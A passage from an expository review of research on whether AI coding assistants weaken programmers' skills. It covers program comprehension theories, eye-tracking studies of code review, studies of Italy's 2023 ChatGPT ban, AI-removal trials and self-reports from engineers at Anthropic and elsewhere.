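The test also can't distinguish weak debugging skills from unfamiliarity with the program. A skilled developer who had spent 48 minutes clicking through generated code might have struggled too, though presumably less. Testing participants on the same kind of bug in a program none of them had seen would have removed the advantage of knowing one's own code, and any remaining gap would have pointed to debugging skill. Because the participants were novices using an unfamiliar library, that gap would reflect skills they had failed to form during the session. It would reveal little about experienced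 developers, who could already debug before they started using AI.

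## Reading and reviewing code: what program comprehension research shows

Before programmers can debug or approve code they didn't write, they have to work out what it does. Researchers call this program comprehension and developed many of their theories about it in the 1980s, long before AI wrote code. The researchers found that experienced programmers rarely read every line with equal care. They recognize familiar patterns, guess what the code is for and check some of the details. This makes them fast, and it could also lead them to approve AI-written code that looks ordinary but is wrong.

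### How programmers make sense of code

Suppose a company wants to know the average order among clients who bought something this month, and an AI writes this function:

```python
def average_order(orders):
    total = 0
    clients = 0
    for order in orders:
        total += order.quantity
        clients += 1
    return total / clients
```

The list has an entry for every client, including those who ordered nothing, so the function divides by too many clients and the average is too low. Pennington's *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs* (1986) contains a similar sample program that computes the average both ways.

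In 1983 Ruven Brooks proposed that programmers understand code from the top down. As *Theories, Methods and Tools in Program Comprehension* summarizes his theory, readers start with a hypothesis about the whole program, break it into smaller hypotheses and test those against the code. They rely on "beacons", details that usually signal a particular purpose. Here the function's name suggests an average, and the running total and final division seem to confirm it, so a reader who stopped there would approve the code.

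Pennington found that even experts often work out what a program does step by step before they work out its purpose. In the first of two experiments in *Expert Programmer Comprehension of Computer Programs* (Pennington, 1986), 80 professional programmers with about ten years' experience studied eight short programs and answered questions about them. They were faster and more accurate when asked about the order in which steps ran than when asked what the steps were for. Someone reading the order function this way would soon know that the loop adds up quantities and counts clients, but might not yet have asked which clients it should count.

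For the second experiment, Pennington invited back the 40 programmers who had scored in the top and bottom quarters. They studied a 200-line program that allocated space for cables in a building, and at first they again understood the sequence of steps best. After modifying the program, they understood its purpose and its use of data better, apparently at the expense of the sequence. Everyone made the modification, so extra time with the program may explain some of the shift. But the shift was larger among those who had to think aloud, which Pennington takes as a sign that the task mattered as well as the time. If so, a reviewer who only reads a change may never understand its purpose and use of data as well as someone who has to alter it.

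The best readers also kept moving between the code and the real objects it stood for, such as cables and buildings, and used each to check their understanding of the other. Some of the weakest readers followed the code in detail but rarely asked why it did what it did. Others guessed its purpose from a few variable names, and a few of them invented "rather fanciful stories". A reviewer would catch the bug in the order function by checking the code against the real world, because nothing in the code shows that some clients shouldn't count.

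In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Soloway and Ehrlich offered a third account, based on what experts already know. They argued that experts have a stock of "plans", standard fragments of code for common jobs such as keeping a running total. Experts also know the conventions for combining them, such as giving a variable a name that matches what it holds. Pennington suggests there are hundreds of these plans, maybe thousands.

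Later researchers mostly concluded that programmers use all of these methods. Readers tend to work from the top down when the code is of a familiar kind and build up from the details when it isn't. In 1986, Stanley Letovsky described programmers as opportunists who switch methods depending on what they find. Von Mayrhauser and Vans observed the same mixture in people working on large programs and combined the earlier theories into a single model.

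### Code that looks right

Soloway and Ehrlich removed a line from a program and asked people to fill it in. Experts did much better than novices when the program followed the usual conventions. When it broke them, for example by using the name `max` for a variable that held the smallest number, the experts lost much of their advantage. People tended to fill in what would normally go there. Experts' skill at reading code therefore depends partly on knowing how programmers usually write it.

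AI models learn from huge amounts of human code and mostly follow its conventions, so experts should find AI-written code fairly easy to read. The danger is code that follows the conventions and is still wrong. Soloway and Ehrlich's awkward programs were closer to the opposite case, since they looked strange but weren't broken. Applying their result to AI therefore takes an extra step, which Pennington provides by describing how reading by plans would work. A partial match is enough to bring a plan to mind, and the reader then either looks for the remaining details or assumes they are there. The order function completely matches the plan for an average, so an expert may have little reason to look further.

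Experience would still help with some faults. An expert would probably notice that the function crashes on an empty list, because averages often fail that way. The wrong count is harder to notice because it is wrong only if you know what the company asked for. This suggests that expert reviewers will catch common programming mistakes more reliably than correct code for the wrong task. This is a prediction, because these early experiments used only code written by people.

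Soloway and Ehrlich noted that programs are harder to understand when the parts of one plan are spread across different places. A coding agent that edits a dozen files at once may produce changes that are hard to review for this reason.

### The theory of a program

Recognizing plans helps someone understand a page of code, but changing a large program sensibly takes a different kind of knowledge. Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, called this knowledge the program's theory and argued that it is the main product of programming, while the code and its documentation are secondary. Programmers who have the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world and why it is written as it is. They can also see how a requested feature resembles what the program already does, and so where it belongs.

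Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. A second group of programmers wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language, and the original group gave them the code, full documentation and personal advice. Even so, in several major proposals the second group overlooked facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and suggested patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity. The original programmers saw this immediately and suggested simpler solutions that fitted the existing design. About ten years later, after other programmers had worked on the compiler without the original group's guidance, its original structure was still visible, but the additions had made that structure useless.

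His other example is a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. Programmers who had worked on it since the design stage diagnosed faults using little more than the code and what they already knew. Programmers at the sites that used the system had documentation and guidance from its producer, but regularly ran into problems that the first group could easily solve.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it keeps running. He called rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible", but then said that reviving a program is costly at best and may produce a different theory. He thought a new team should usually rewrite the program from scratch. His two examples are too few to establish a claim this strong, and programmers routinely take over other people's code. The compiler story is more convincing as evidence that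 newcomers can make changes that work but gradually ruin a design.

In Naur's terms, perhaps nobody has ever had the full theory of a program that an agent wrote. The person who instructed the agent may know well what the program is for, but they are less likely to know why each part is written as it is, or whether the agent's next change fits the design.

A blog post by Storey (2026), *cognitive debt*, builds directly on Naur's idea. She describes a program's theory as spread in fragments across the minds of many developers, and cognitive debt as the loss of that shared theory. She argues that the effort of writing code, even messy code, gives people at least a partial mental model of it, which people who accept generated code may not build. Her signs of cognitive debt include developers who are afraid to change the code, changes with surprising results, newcomers who can't get up to speed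 and a team that depends on one or two people. Teams had all of these problems before AI, so their presence doesn't show that AI caused them.

*The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026) hypothesizes that the problem could reinforce itself. AI may add code faster while people understand less of it, and as shortcuts build up in the larger program, people may find it harder to maintain their theory of the program. The paper calls for research on this hypothesis.

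Storey is more hopeful than Naur about repairing the damage. She thinks written goals and reasons are important enough to give their absence a name, "intent debt". She also suggests that developers explain to one another code they didn't write, or have an agent reimplement a feature in a different way. Having an agent reimplement a feature resembles Naur's advice to start again, but his new team would have rebuilt the theory by doing the work themselves. It is less clear that people would rebuild it by watching an agent. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a tool that keeps some of the effort with people. AI suggests places in the code worth explaining, and developers choose among them and write the guided tour. The demonstration is a tour of the tool's own code, so it doesn't show whether the tool helps a team.

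### What code review finds

Most teams have another developer read a change before they accept it. Developers review code to find faults, but also to share knowledge and keep track of each other's work, according to research summarized in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026). That research includes Bacchelli and Bird (2013), who found that understanding the code was one of the main difficulties in reviewing it, and Pascarella and colleagues (2018), who found that reviewers often need information about the code's context before they can judge a change properly.

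Most changes made after a code review have little to do with whether the program works. Khojah and colleagues report that in a 2014 study of open-source projects by Beller and colleagues, only about 15% of the changes fixed problems with the program's behavior, such as faulty logic or larger defects. The rest made the code easier to maintain, for example by improving its structure or documentation. Because the figure counts only changes that people made, it doesn't show what share of the defects reviewers found. It does suggest that catching bugs was never the main function of review, even when a person had written the code and could explain it.

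Some reviewers also rely on the author to deal with any issues that remain when they approve a change. That works if the author knows the code well, but a developer who submits an agent's work may know little more about it than the reviewer does. Developers interviewed by Khojah and colleagues disagreed about whether the author or the reviewer was responsible for checking AI-written code.

### Code labelled as AI-written

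Khojah and colleagues tested whether people read code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. The participants were 32 software practitioners from 20 organizations in two European countries, with an average of seven years' experience. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file, while a device tracked their eye movements. In two of the files, labels marked one or two passages as written by an AI tool and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them, but people had written all of the code. The same passages were labeled for some participants and not for others, so any difference came from the label.

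Participants spent longer looking at labelled code when it was fairly complex, but the label made almost no difference for very short or simple passages. On a six-line passage that took about 15 seconds to read, the label added about five seconds. On a 25-line passage, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%.

The researchers also measured how far people's eyes jumped between one point and the next, since shorter jumps usually mean closer reading. The label had no clear effect on jump length. Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers gave labelled code more time but read it no more thoroughly, although several had said they were being more careful. That conclusion may be too harsh, because someone who spends an extra 15 seconds on the same lines may be thinking harder about them without making shorter jumps.

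The experiment can't show whether the extra time helped participants find faults, because the researchers didn't count how many anyone found. They planted faults in the files to make the task realistic, but told participants they wouldn't be assessed. An older eye-tracking study they cite found that people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, but that is only a correlation.

Twenty of the 32 reviewers said they used the same criteria for all of the code. Among the twelve who changed their criteria, those who trusted AI more tended to look for poor style and inconsistency, and those who trusted it less tended to check the logic. A reviewer who trusts AI to get the logic right would be especially likely to miss the bug in the order function.

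Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review. Some read it first as an explanation of the code, while others treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it. The second approach resembles the cross-checking that Pennington saw in her best readers, but it can fail if the prompt is wrong. For example, the faulty function would satisfy a prompt that asked only for "the average order".

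Some evidence suggests that people repair code better when they know where it came from. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 laboratory study in which 28 developers could not reliably recognize AI-generated code by themselves. When told that an AI had generated it, they searched and verified more, and their repairs improved. Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, report that knowing the code's origin also raised developers' mental workload in a 2024 study that appears to be the same one. The improvement in repairs may not last, because if agents write nearly all of a program, almost every file will be labeled as AI-generated, and the labels would not help reviewers decide which parts to check more closely.

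### Can other developers extend AI-assisted code?

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), a study of 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, found no sign that developers struggled with code they inherited from people who had used AI. If that code had been hard to understand, they should have struggled. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned new participants to extend one of the resulting programs without AI.

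The new developers took about as long to extend code written with AI as code written without it, and the quality of their results didn't differ significantly. This doesn't rule out a difference, but a further analysis suggested that any advantage to the AI-assisted code was small at most, and Borg and colleagues saw no consistent warning signs that it would be harder to maintain. The first phase was also quicker with AI, by a median of 30.7%, so the original developers seem to have saved time without making the code harder for others to extend.

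This is good evidence against the idea that AI assistance simply fills programs with unreadable code. It carries more weight than most studies in this area because the researchers registered their plan in advance and tested mainly professionals. It also counts somewhat against Naur's view, since people who had never learned the program's theory managed to extend it. But they made only one addition to a fairly small program, while Naur described damage that built up over years.

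Everyone in the second phase was new to the program, so the experiment didn't test how well developers understood their own code. Developers who had used AI in the first phase might have understood their code less well than those who hadn't, and the results would have looked the same. The web game experiment did test developers on their own code, and the agent users understood less of it. These findings are compatible because AI-assisted code may be as clear to newcomers as any other code, even if its author understands it less well than they would have without AI.

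Which finding matters more depends on who will maintain the program. The result from Borg and colleagues is somewhat reassuring for a company whose developers often change projects, since it already depends on people reading unfamiliar code. A small team that expects the people who wrote the code to diagnose faults quickly has more to lose.

Borg and colleagues ran the experiment in late 2024, before coding agents were common. They name excess code and cognitive debt as questions for later research. An agent can produce far more code than an assistant that a developer uses to add one feature, so the next developer has more to read, even if each part is clear.

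### Does reviewing skill come from writing code?

Reviewers draw on several kinds of knowledge, and some depend on writing code more than others. They can probably learn conventions of style and structure by reading, and software can check many of these automatically. They need to understand the business to know which clients an average should include. Writing code seems more important for learning plans, the standard patterns programmers use for common tasks, because people usually learn these by using them, and the generation effect suggests that they remember code better when they produce it themselves. Programmers also learn how code tends to fail largely by fixing their own mistakes.

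Writing probably matters most for understanding a particular program. Pennington's programmers understood the purpose of the cable program better after modifying it. Naur compared learning a program's theory to learning a musical instrument, where the most important part is doing it under guidance. In both cases, people worked on an existing program rather than writing one from scratch. Reviewers might therefore gain much of the benefit by regularly changing the code themselves, without writing all of it.

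Years of writing code don't guarantee skill at reading it. Pennington's weakest readers were also experienced professionals, and they differed from the best in how they read. If people can learn to check code against its real-world purpose, they may be able to learn some of a reviewer's skill without writing much code. A sense of what is likely to be wrong would be harder to teach.

Burelli and colleagues recorded students' brain activity, eye movements, skin conductance and heart rate while the students programmed with and without AI. One brain measure suggested that students were less mentally engaged when using AI in the first task, and their blinking suggested the same in the second, but skin conductance and heart rate didn't distinguish the two conditions. In earlier imaging studies they review, reading and writing code both activated brain regions involved in attention and working memory,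 but that overlap can't show whether practice at writing code makes someone better at reading it.

No study appears to have tested directly whether people need to write code to become good at reviewing it. The Trio experiment comes fairly close, but it measured knowledge of a new library after one session. A direct test would compare two similar groups of beginners. One group would write programs for several months, while the other would direct an agent and review its work for the same number of hours. Both groups would then look for faults in programs that neither had seen, without AI or a failing test as a starting point. Some of those faults should look as ordinary as the one in the order function.

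## What happens when the assistant is taken away

If programmers depend on AI, their work should suffer when they suddenly lose it. The effects of a sudden loss are easier to interpret than those of adoption, because a ban or an outage affects everyone at once, whereas people choose when to start using a tool. In spring 2023 Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks, and two research teams used the ban to study programmers. They disagree about whether the least experienced programmers got more or less done without ChatGPT.

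A programmer who loses a useful AI assistant gets less done even if she is as skilled as she was before she had it, so even a clear drop in output wouldn't prove skill atrophy. To detect atrophy, researchers have to compare how well programmers work without AI now with how well they worked before they started using it.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied customer support workers at a large software company who used an AI system that suggested replies during chats with customers. When the system went down, workers were still more productive than they had been before they first had it. The gains were larger among those who had used it longer or followed its suggestions more closely, so they had apparently learned from it. Taking a tool away can therefore reveal learning as well as dependence, though programmers might learn less from a coding agent because they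 can accept its code without reading it.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) tracked 36,358 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. It compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over the last four working days before Italy's ban on ChatGPT and the first four after it.

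Their method, called difference-in-differences, uses the other countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before)

Suppose 23% of Italian users produced something on a typical day before the ban and 26% afterwards, while the share elsewhere rose from 23% to 24%. Italy's share rose by three percentage points, but one of those would presumably have come without the ban, so the estimated effect is two points. This estimate is valid only if activity in Italy would otherwise have changed as it did elsewhere. Researchers can't test that directly, but they can check whether activity in Italy and elsewhere followed similar trends before the ban. Neither team found a clear sign that the trends differed.

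On each of the first two working days of the ban, less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something, an increase of roughly two percentage points from about 23% on a typical day. The increase shrank over the next two days. Experienced users' overall output did not clearly change, but they closed slightly fewer "issues", the entries on a project's list of bug reports and requests. Kreitmeir and Raschky interpret this as a loss on routine work such as debugging. However, the evidence for the drop in closed issues is weak (*p* < 0.1), and they did not measure debugging directly.

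Losing ChatGPT in 2023 may have helped beginners because they stopped wasting time on its wrong answers. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect, and people overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Alternatively, beginners may have found ChatGPT distracting.

"Less experienced" here means having opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later, so the group includes veteran programmers who joined late. Project owners also accepted more of this group's proposed changes after the ban, which suggests that quality improved, although some of the increase may have been a rebound. When Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated the analysis as if the ban had come a week earlier, acceptance appeared to fall in Italy during the week they had used as their baseline.

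### A second study of the same ban

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, watched more people for longer and found that output fell.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | 36,358 | 88,022 |
| Compared Italy with | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | 4 working days before, 4 during | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after |
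| Least experienced group | Accounts opened in 2017 or later | Newest quarter of accounts |
| Overall output | No clear change | Down 6.4% |
| Output of least experienced | About 10% more likely to produce something, for two days | Down 15.2% |

Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to judge software development, which goes through cycles of design, coding, testing and feedback. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the largest fall in their own weekly estimates, 7.9%, came in the first week of the ban. That week includes all four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied.

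The teams also measured output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly looked at whether a user produced anything on a given day, while the other team counted contributions. But when Kreitmeir and Raschky counted contributions too, they still found an increase among less experienced users. They found no overall change only when they allowed Italy its own trend over the eight days. Without that adjustment, overall output rose significantly, which widens the disagreement. Neither result is solid enough to show whether ChatGPT made beginners more productive in 2023, let alone whether it weakened their skills.

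Bonabi and colleagues also report that ChatGPT increased knowledge sharing by 9.6%, measured by how often people reviewed others' code, reported issues and joined discussions. But knowledge sharing did not clearly fall during the ban. It rose after the ban ended, compared with the weeks before the ban, when people also had ChatGPT, so access alone may not explain the rise. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that getting the tool back freed up time for helping others. People could also have been catching up on work they had put off.

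Bonabi and colleagues' third result was that "skill acquisition" fell by 8.4% during the ban, although the evidence was again weak (*p* < 0.1). The fall was clearer, at 15.2%, among users of intermediate experience. But they counted someone as acquiring a skill when a new programming language appeared in their projects. A person who has ChatGPT write a program in Rust meets that definition even if they can't write any Rust themselves. The measure therefore reflects what people attempt with help more than what they have learned.

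### Why the ban can't settle the question of atrophy

ChatGPT had been out for only four months when Italy blocked it, so experienced programmers' skills had little time to fade. It was also far weaker than the agents programmers use in late 2026, so losing it was a milder test of dependence than losing an agent that writes nearly all their code.

Some Italians also got around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and in the use of Tor, which hides a user's location. Bonabi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by looking only at the first week, when they assumed few people had found a way around the ban. The early jump in searches casts some doubt on that assumption. If many people kept using ChatGPT, both studies probably underestimate the effect of losing it.

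The teams also disagree about which other tools were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that people could still use the chatbots Claude and Bard. Bonabi and colleagues give later European release dates for both and conclude that nobody in Italy could have switched to them. Bonabi and colleagues are probably right about those two chatbots, because their dates are specific. Both teams agree that GitHub Copilot remained available.

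People can also produce less without AI because they are waiting for it to come back. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked ten frequent users in South Korea to go without language models for four working days. Some postponed tasks until the study was over or dropped them. The only professional developer in the group said he couldn't even catch a bug. Oh and colleagues caution against treating such gaps as skill degradation, since people had organized their work around having the tool. GitHub activity is also an imperfect measure of useful work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that large gains on coding tasks only partly translated into software that people used.

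### Brief help, then none

Experiments can remove AI more cleanly than a government can. Liu and colleagues did this in all three randomized trials in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In each trial, half or slightly more of the participants could use GPT-5 for most of the problems. In the fractions trials, the researchers had given GPT-5 the questions and solutions in advance, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?" The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning, and everyone worked on three final problems alone. Each session took about 13 to 15 minutes.

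| Trial | People analyzed | Solved alone, after AI / never had AI | Effect on solving (*d*) | Skipped, after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% / 74% | −0.45 | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% / 77% | −0.20 | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 | 8% / 1% |

Participants could skip any problem and faced no penalty for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as giving up. They conclude that AI reduced persistence as well as performance.

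The first trial exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but AI users could pass this check with the AI's answers. As a result, the exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. The second trial screened everyone with a short test before the AI appeared, and the effect on solving fell by more than half. It is the largest trial and the best designed, so its estimate of about six percentage points deserves the most weight. (The effect of 0.42 that Fan gives for the trials together matches the reading trial alone.)

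The evidence on giving up is weaker. In the second trial, the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.239). The difference was clear in the reading trial, but that trial was much smaller.

How people used the AI was related to how they did afterwards, as in the Trio experiment. In the second fractions trial, the 61% who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. Those who asked for hints may have been stronger or more motivated to begin with, even though the groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems beforehand. That short test probably missed such a difference among the people who had the AI but reported not using it. They solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group that never had it, although both had practised alone.

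These trials don't show atrophy either, because people don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. The people without AI had just worked through about a dozen problems, while many AI users had practiced much less. Liu and colleagues also suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder. They tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

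It is reasonable to expect something similar in programming, because debugging requires people to keep going after several failed attempts. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles, which are closer to programming than fractions are. People who had asked a simulated AI for help did worse once it was gone, though this may be because weaker solvers asked more often. Their later performance was more closely related to how much reasoning they still did themselves than to how many requests they made.

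But the effect probably won't be the same size for working programmers. Participants in the fractions trials lost nothing by skipping a problem, whereas a developer whose payment system is down has to keep trying. She would probably give up on solving it herself and go back to the AI. Programming experiments that removed AI have also had mixed results. Sankaranarayanan's novices were much worse at repairing their apps after unrestricted use of AI, while the students in *(Im)Paired Programming* extended their games about as well as those who had never had the agent.

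Some evidence covers longer exposure, but it concerns schoolchildren. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues with 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students. After adopting AI, students scored higher on homework but lower on closed-book exams. The researchers did not assign AI at random, and the result concerns skill formation more than skill loss.

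### The missing test of experienced developers

No published study appears to have tested experienced developers without AI both before and after months of heavy use. Such a test would be the most direct way to find out whether they are losing skills, and researchers have attempted similar comparisons with doctors and accountants. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) says that the evidence on deskilling in software engineering is limited to industry activity data and self-report, with "causal evidence pending". *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review, is more confident that there is evidence of skill atrophy, but it relies partly on Anthropic's work on skill formation, which concerns skills people never gained.

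Several studies follow developers over time, but they don't measure how well developers work without the assistant. *Evolving with AI* (2026) found that the number of characters AI users typed grew by an average of 587 each month, compared with 75 for non-users. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed professional engineers twice, and in the second survey 82% said they spent less time writing code. That suggests they were getting less practice, but nobody tested what they could still do without AI.

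Two experiments by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, came closer. In both, experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. In the first, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), tasks took 19% longer with AI on average. Developers who had used the AI editor Cursor for more than 50 hours were faster with AI than without it. This could be because they had learned to use the tool, but the paper points out that their unaided skills may also have atrophied. Comparing their speed with and without AI can't distinguish these explanations, because either one would make AI look more helpful.

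Ten of the developers returned for the second experiment, which began in August 2025, so they worked without AI on some tasks in both experiments. METR (2026) reports that AI now reduced their time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. It doesn't report whether they had become slower without AI. If they had, harder tasks could explain the slowdown, because the tasks differed between the experiments.

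The second experiment also shows why the missing test of skill loss is getting harder to run. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks where METR had ruled out AI. A test of skill loss would have the same problems, and the people who rely most on AI would be the most likely to avoid it. METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50 for the second experiment, which probably made recruitment harder, and it suggests shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay.

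A useful study could start with developers who are about to adopt coding agents. They would debug and review programs without AI, then do the same six months or a year later with different programs of equal difficulty. The programs should be new to everyone, because otherwise the test would partly measure comprehension debt. A similar group that kept writing most of its own code would show how much scores change anyway, although such groups are becoming hard to find. The study could also retest people after a few days of practice. A developer who recovers by the end of the week is only rusty, which her employer could plan for much more easily than a lasting loss.

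## What working developers report about their own skills

Nobody has directly tested whether experienced developers are losing skills, so most of the evidence comes from asking them. Many say AI lets them take on work they couldn't have done before. Some also say they are forgetting how to do things they used to do well. Developers can probably describe accurately how their work has changed, but they are less reliable at assessing how much of their skill they have kept.

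### Anthropic's study of its own engineers

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They estimated that they used Claude, the company's AI, in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive (Anthropic, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, 2025). More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work, so they still did a good deal of supervising.

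Fifty-five percent of respondents used Claude daily for debugging, and 42% used it daily to understand code. Both are among the main skills needed to supervise its work. One engineer said that someone who debugs a hard problem alone reads a lot of irrelevant code and documentation but learns how the system works along the way. With Claude, the engineer said, you go straight to the problem and miss that learning. Another worried about never doing the easy version of a task and then struggling with a harder one later.

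Using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it takes coding skills that may fade if people rely on Claude too much. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", and Bainbridge's work on industrial automation anticipated it. One engineer cared more about being able to use AI safely than about being able to work alone. Some engineers occasionally did tasks by hand that they knew Claude could handle, to maintain their skills.

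Others were relaxed about losing skills. One was sure their skills were fading but thought they could regain them if needed. Another had lost only minor skills, such as making charts, and a third said that testing ideas faster had sped up their learning. A senior engineer felt safe because they had learned to recognize a good answer by doing the work "the hard way", but said they would worry more if they were just starting out.

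Anthropic sells Claude, and its staff get early access to new models. Their answers weren't anonymous, since the first question in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* was their name. Anthropic acknowledges that this may have led people to exaggerate Claude's benefits. Their complaints are more believable for the same reason, because an employer is unlikely to be pleased to hear that its product is eroding your skills. But people at an AI company may also think about supervising AI more than most developers do, and so worry about it sooner. Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded and doesn't say how many of them felt they were losing skills, so the study can't show how common the feeling is.

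Anthropic's engineers now get much less practice at writing code. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's programs as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. One employee hadn't written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, they realize they have "no idea what I've been up to anymore". That sounds more like comprehension debt than a lost skill, though developers may find it hard to tell the two apart in themselves.

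### From writing code to checking it

Developers at other companies also say they write less. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Annie Vella and Kelly Blincoe surveyed 158 professional engineers in October 2024 and 101 in April 2025, including 95 who answered both times. The engineers came from 28 countries, though 41% of the first group lived in New Zealand. They rated whether AI had changed the time they spent on six tasks, from 1 (much less) to 5 (much more), with 3 meaning no change. Vella and Blincoe then compared two averages:

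balance = (reviewing + testing + debugging) / 3 − (designing + writing + refactoring) / 3

Among people who answered both surveys, the balance shifted towards checking over the six months, rising from 0.26 to 0.53, a change that is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.006). But the checking tasks still averaged only 2.92 in the second survey. The engineers were reporting that AI had reduced their writing much more than their checking, not that they checked more than they would have without AI.

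Vella and Blincoe suspect that these categories miss some of the work. Someone who reads an AI's suggestion and rejects it may not think of this as "reviewing". They propose a new category, "supervisory engineering work", for directing an AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. The share of engineers whose main concern about AI was the maintainability of its code also rose, from 3% to 19%. That could be an early sign of comprehension debt, or engineers may have seen more bad code.

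The questionnaires also covered skill development, but the paper doesn't report the answers. In a talk published by IT Revolution, Vella says she measured self-efficacy, the belief that one can work out hard problems, with an eight-question scale. Conffab's *Craft in the Time of Agents*, a summary of another talk, describes self-efficacy as her key predictor of who succeeds with AI. Self-efficacy is a form of confidence, though, and a developer with a good assistant could become more confident while getting worse at working alone.

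### Where logs and self-reports disagree

In *Evolving with AI*, Agnia Sergeyuk and colleagues compared what developers say with what they do. They analyzed the activity of 800 developers in JetBrains programming tools from October 2022 to October 2024. Half had used the company's AI assistant every month since April 2024, and the other half had never used it. The researchers also surveyed 62 professionals who had used AI and interviewed five of them.

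| | What survey respondents said about the effect of AI | Monthly trend in logs, AI users | Monthly trend in logs, non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 57% spent less time coding, 15% more | +587 characters typed | +75 |
| Editing code | 44% edited more, 50% saw no change | +102 deletions | +7.6 |
| Using outside code | 37% used more, 19% less | +1 paste | +0.4 |
| Switching context | 26% switched more, 21% less, 53% saw no change | +6.4 returns to the programming window | −7.6 |
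| Quality and debugging | 48% said quality rose, 10% said it fell | No clear change in debugging sessions | −0.46 |

Half of the survey respondents noticed no change in how much they edited, while AI users in the logs deleted more and more. Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that AI often changes work in ways that "elude developers' conscious awareness", but the comparison is too loose to support that. The logs were anonymous and the researchers recruited the survey respondents separately, so they couldn't compare any developer's answers with that developer's own activity. The survey and logs also used different measures. Someone can type more characters in less time, and the number of deleted characters is a poor measure of what most people mean by editing.

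The logs are more useful as evidence about practice. AI users typed more over the two years and started the debugger about as often as before, so there is little sign that they were practicing less. They were already more active than non-users, though, and may have been more motivated. It probably matters more that the logs end before coding agents became common. Developers whose assistant completes lines still have plenty of typing to do, which puts them in a very different position from someone who hasn't written code for five months.

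### New languages, unfamiliar work and time for design

Anthropic staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened without it. Some of that work was outside their specialties. For example, back-end engineers, who normally work on servers and databases, built user interfaces. One told the company's designers "Claude did this - I just prompted it" after impressing them with a complex interface.

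That is a gain in what the engineer can do with AI, but it doesn't show that they can now judge an interface or build one alone. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", and only someone with experience would have recognized the danger. People working outside their specialty are the least likely to have that experience.

Several engineers in Vella and Blincoe's surveys said AI helped them learn. One found it "much easier to pick up new tools, libraries, languages", and others used it to explain old code or clarify concepts. But another engineer said AI destroys the learning process because it provides a working solution without any understanding of why it works. Both accounts could be accurate. In the Trio experiment, people with AI finished their tasks with a new library slightly sooner but learned less about it. That may be acceptable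 for a library someone needs for only one afternoon. A developer who would never have tried a new language without AI may also go on to learn it properly.

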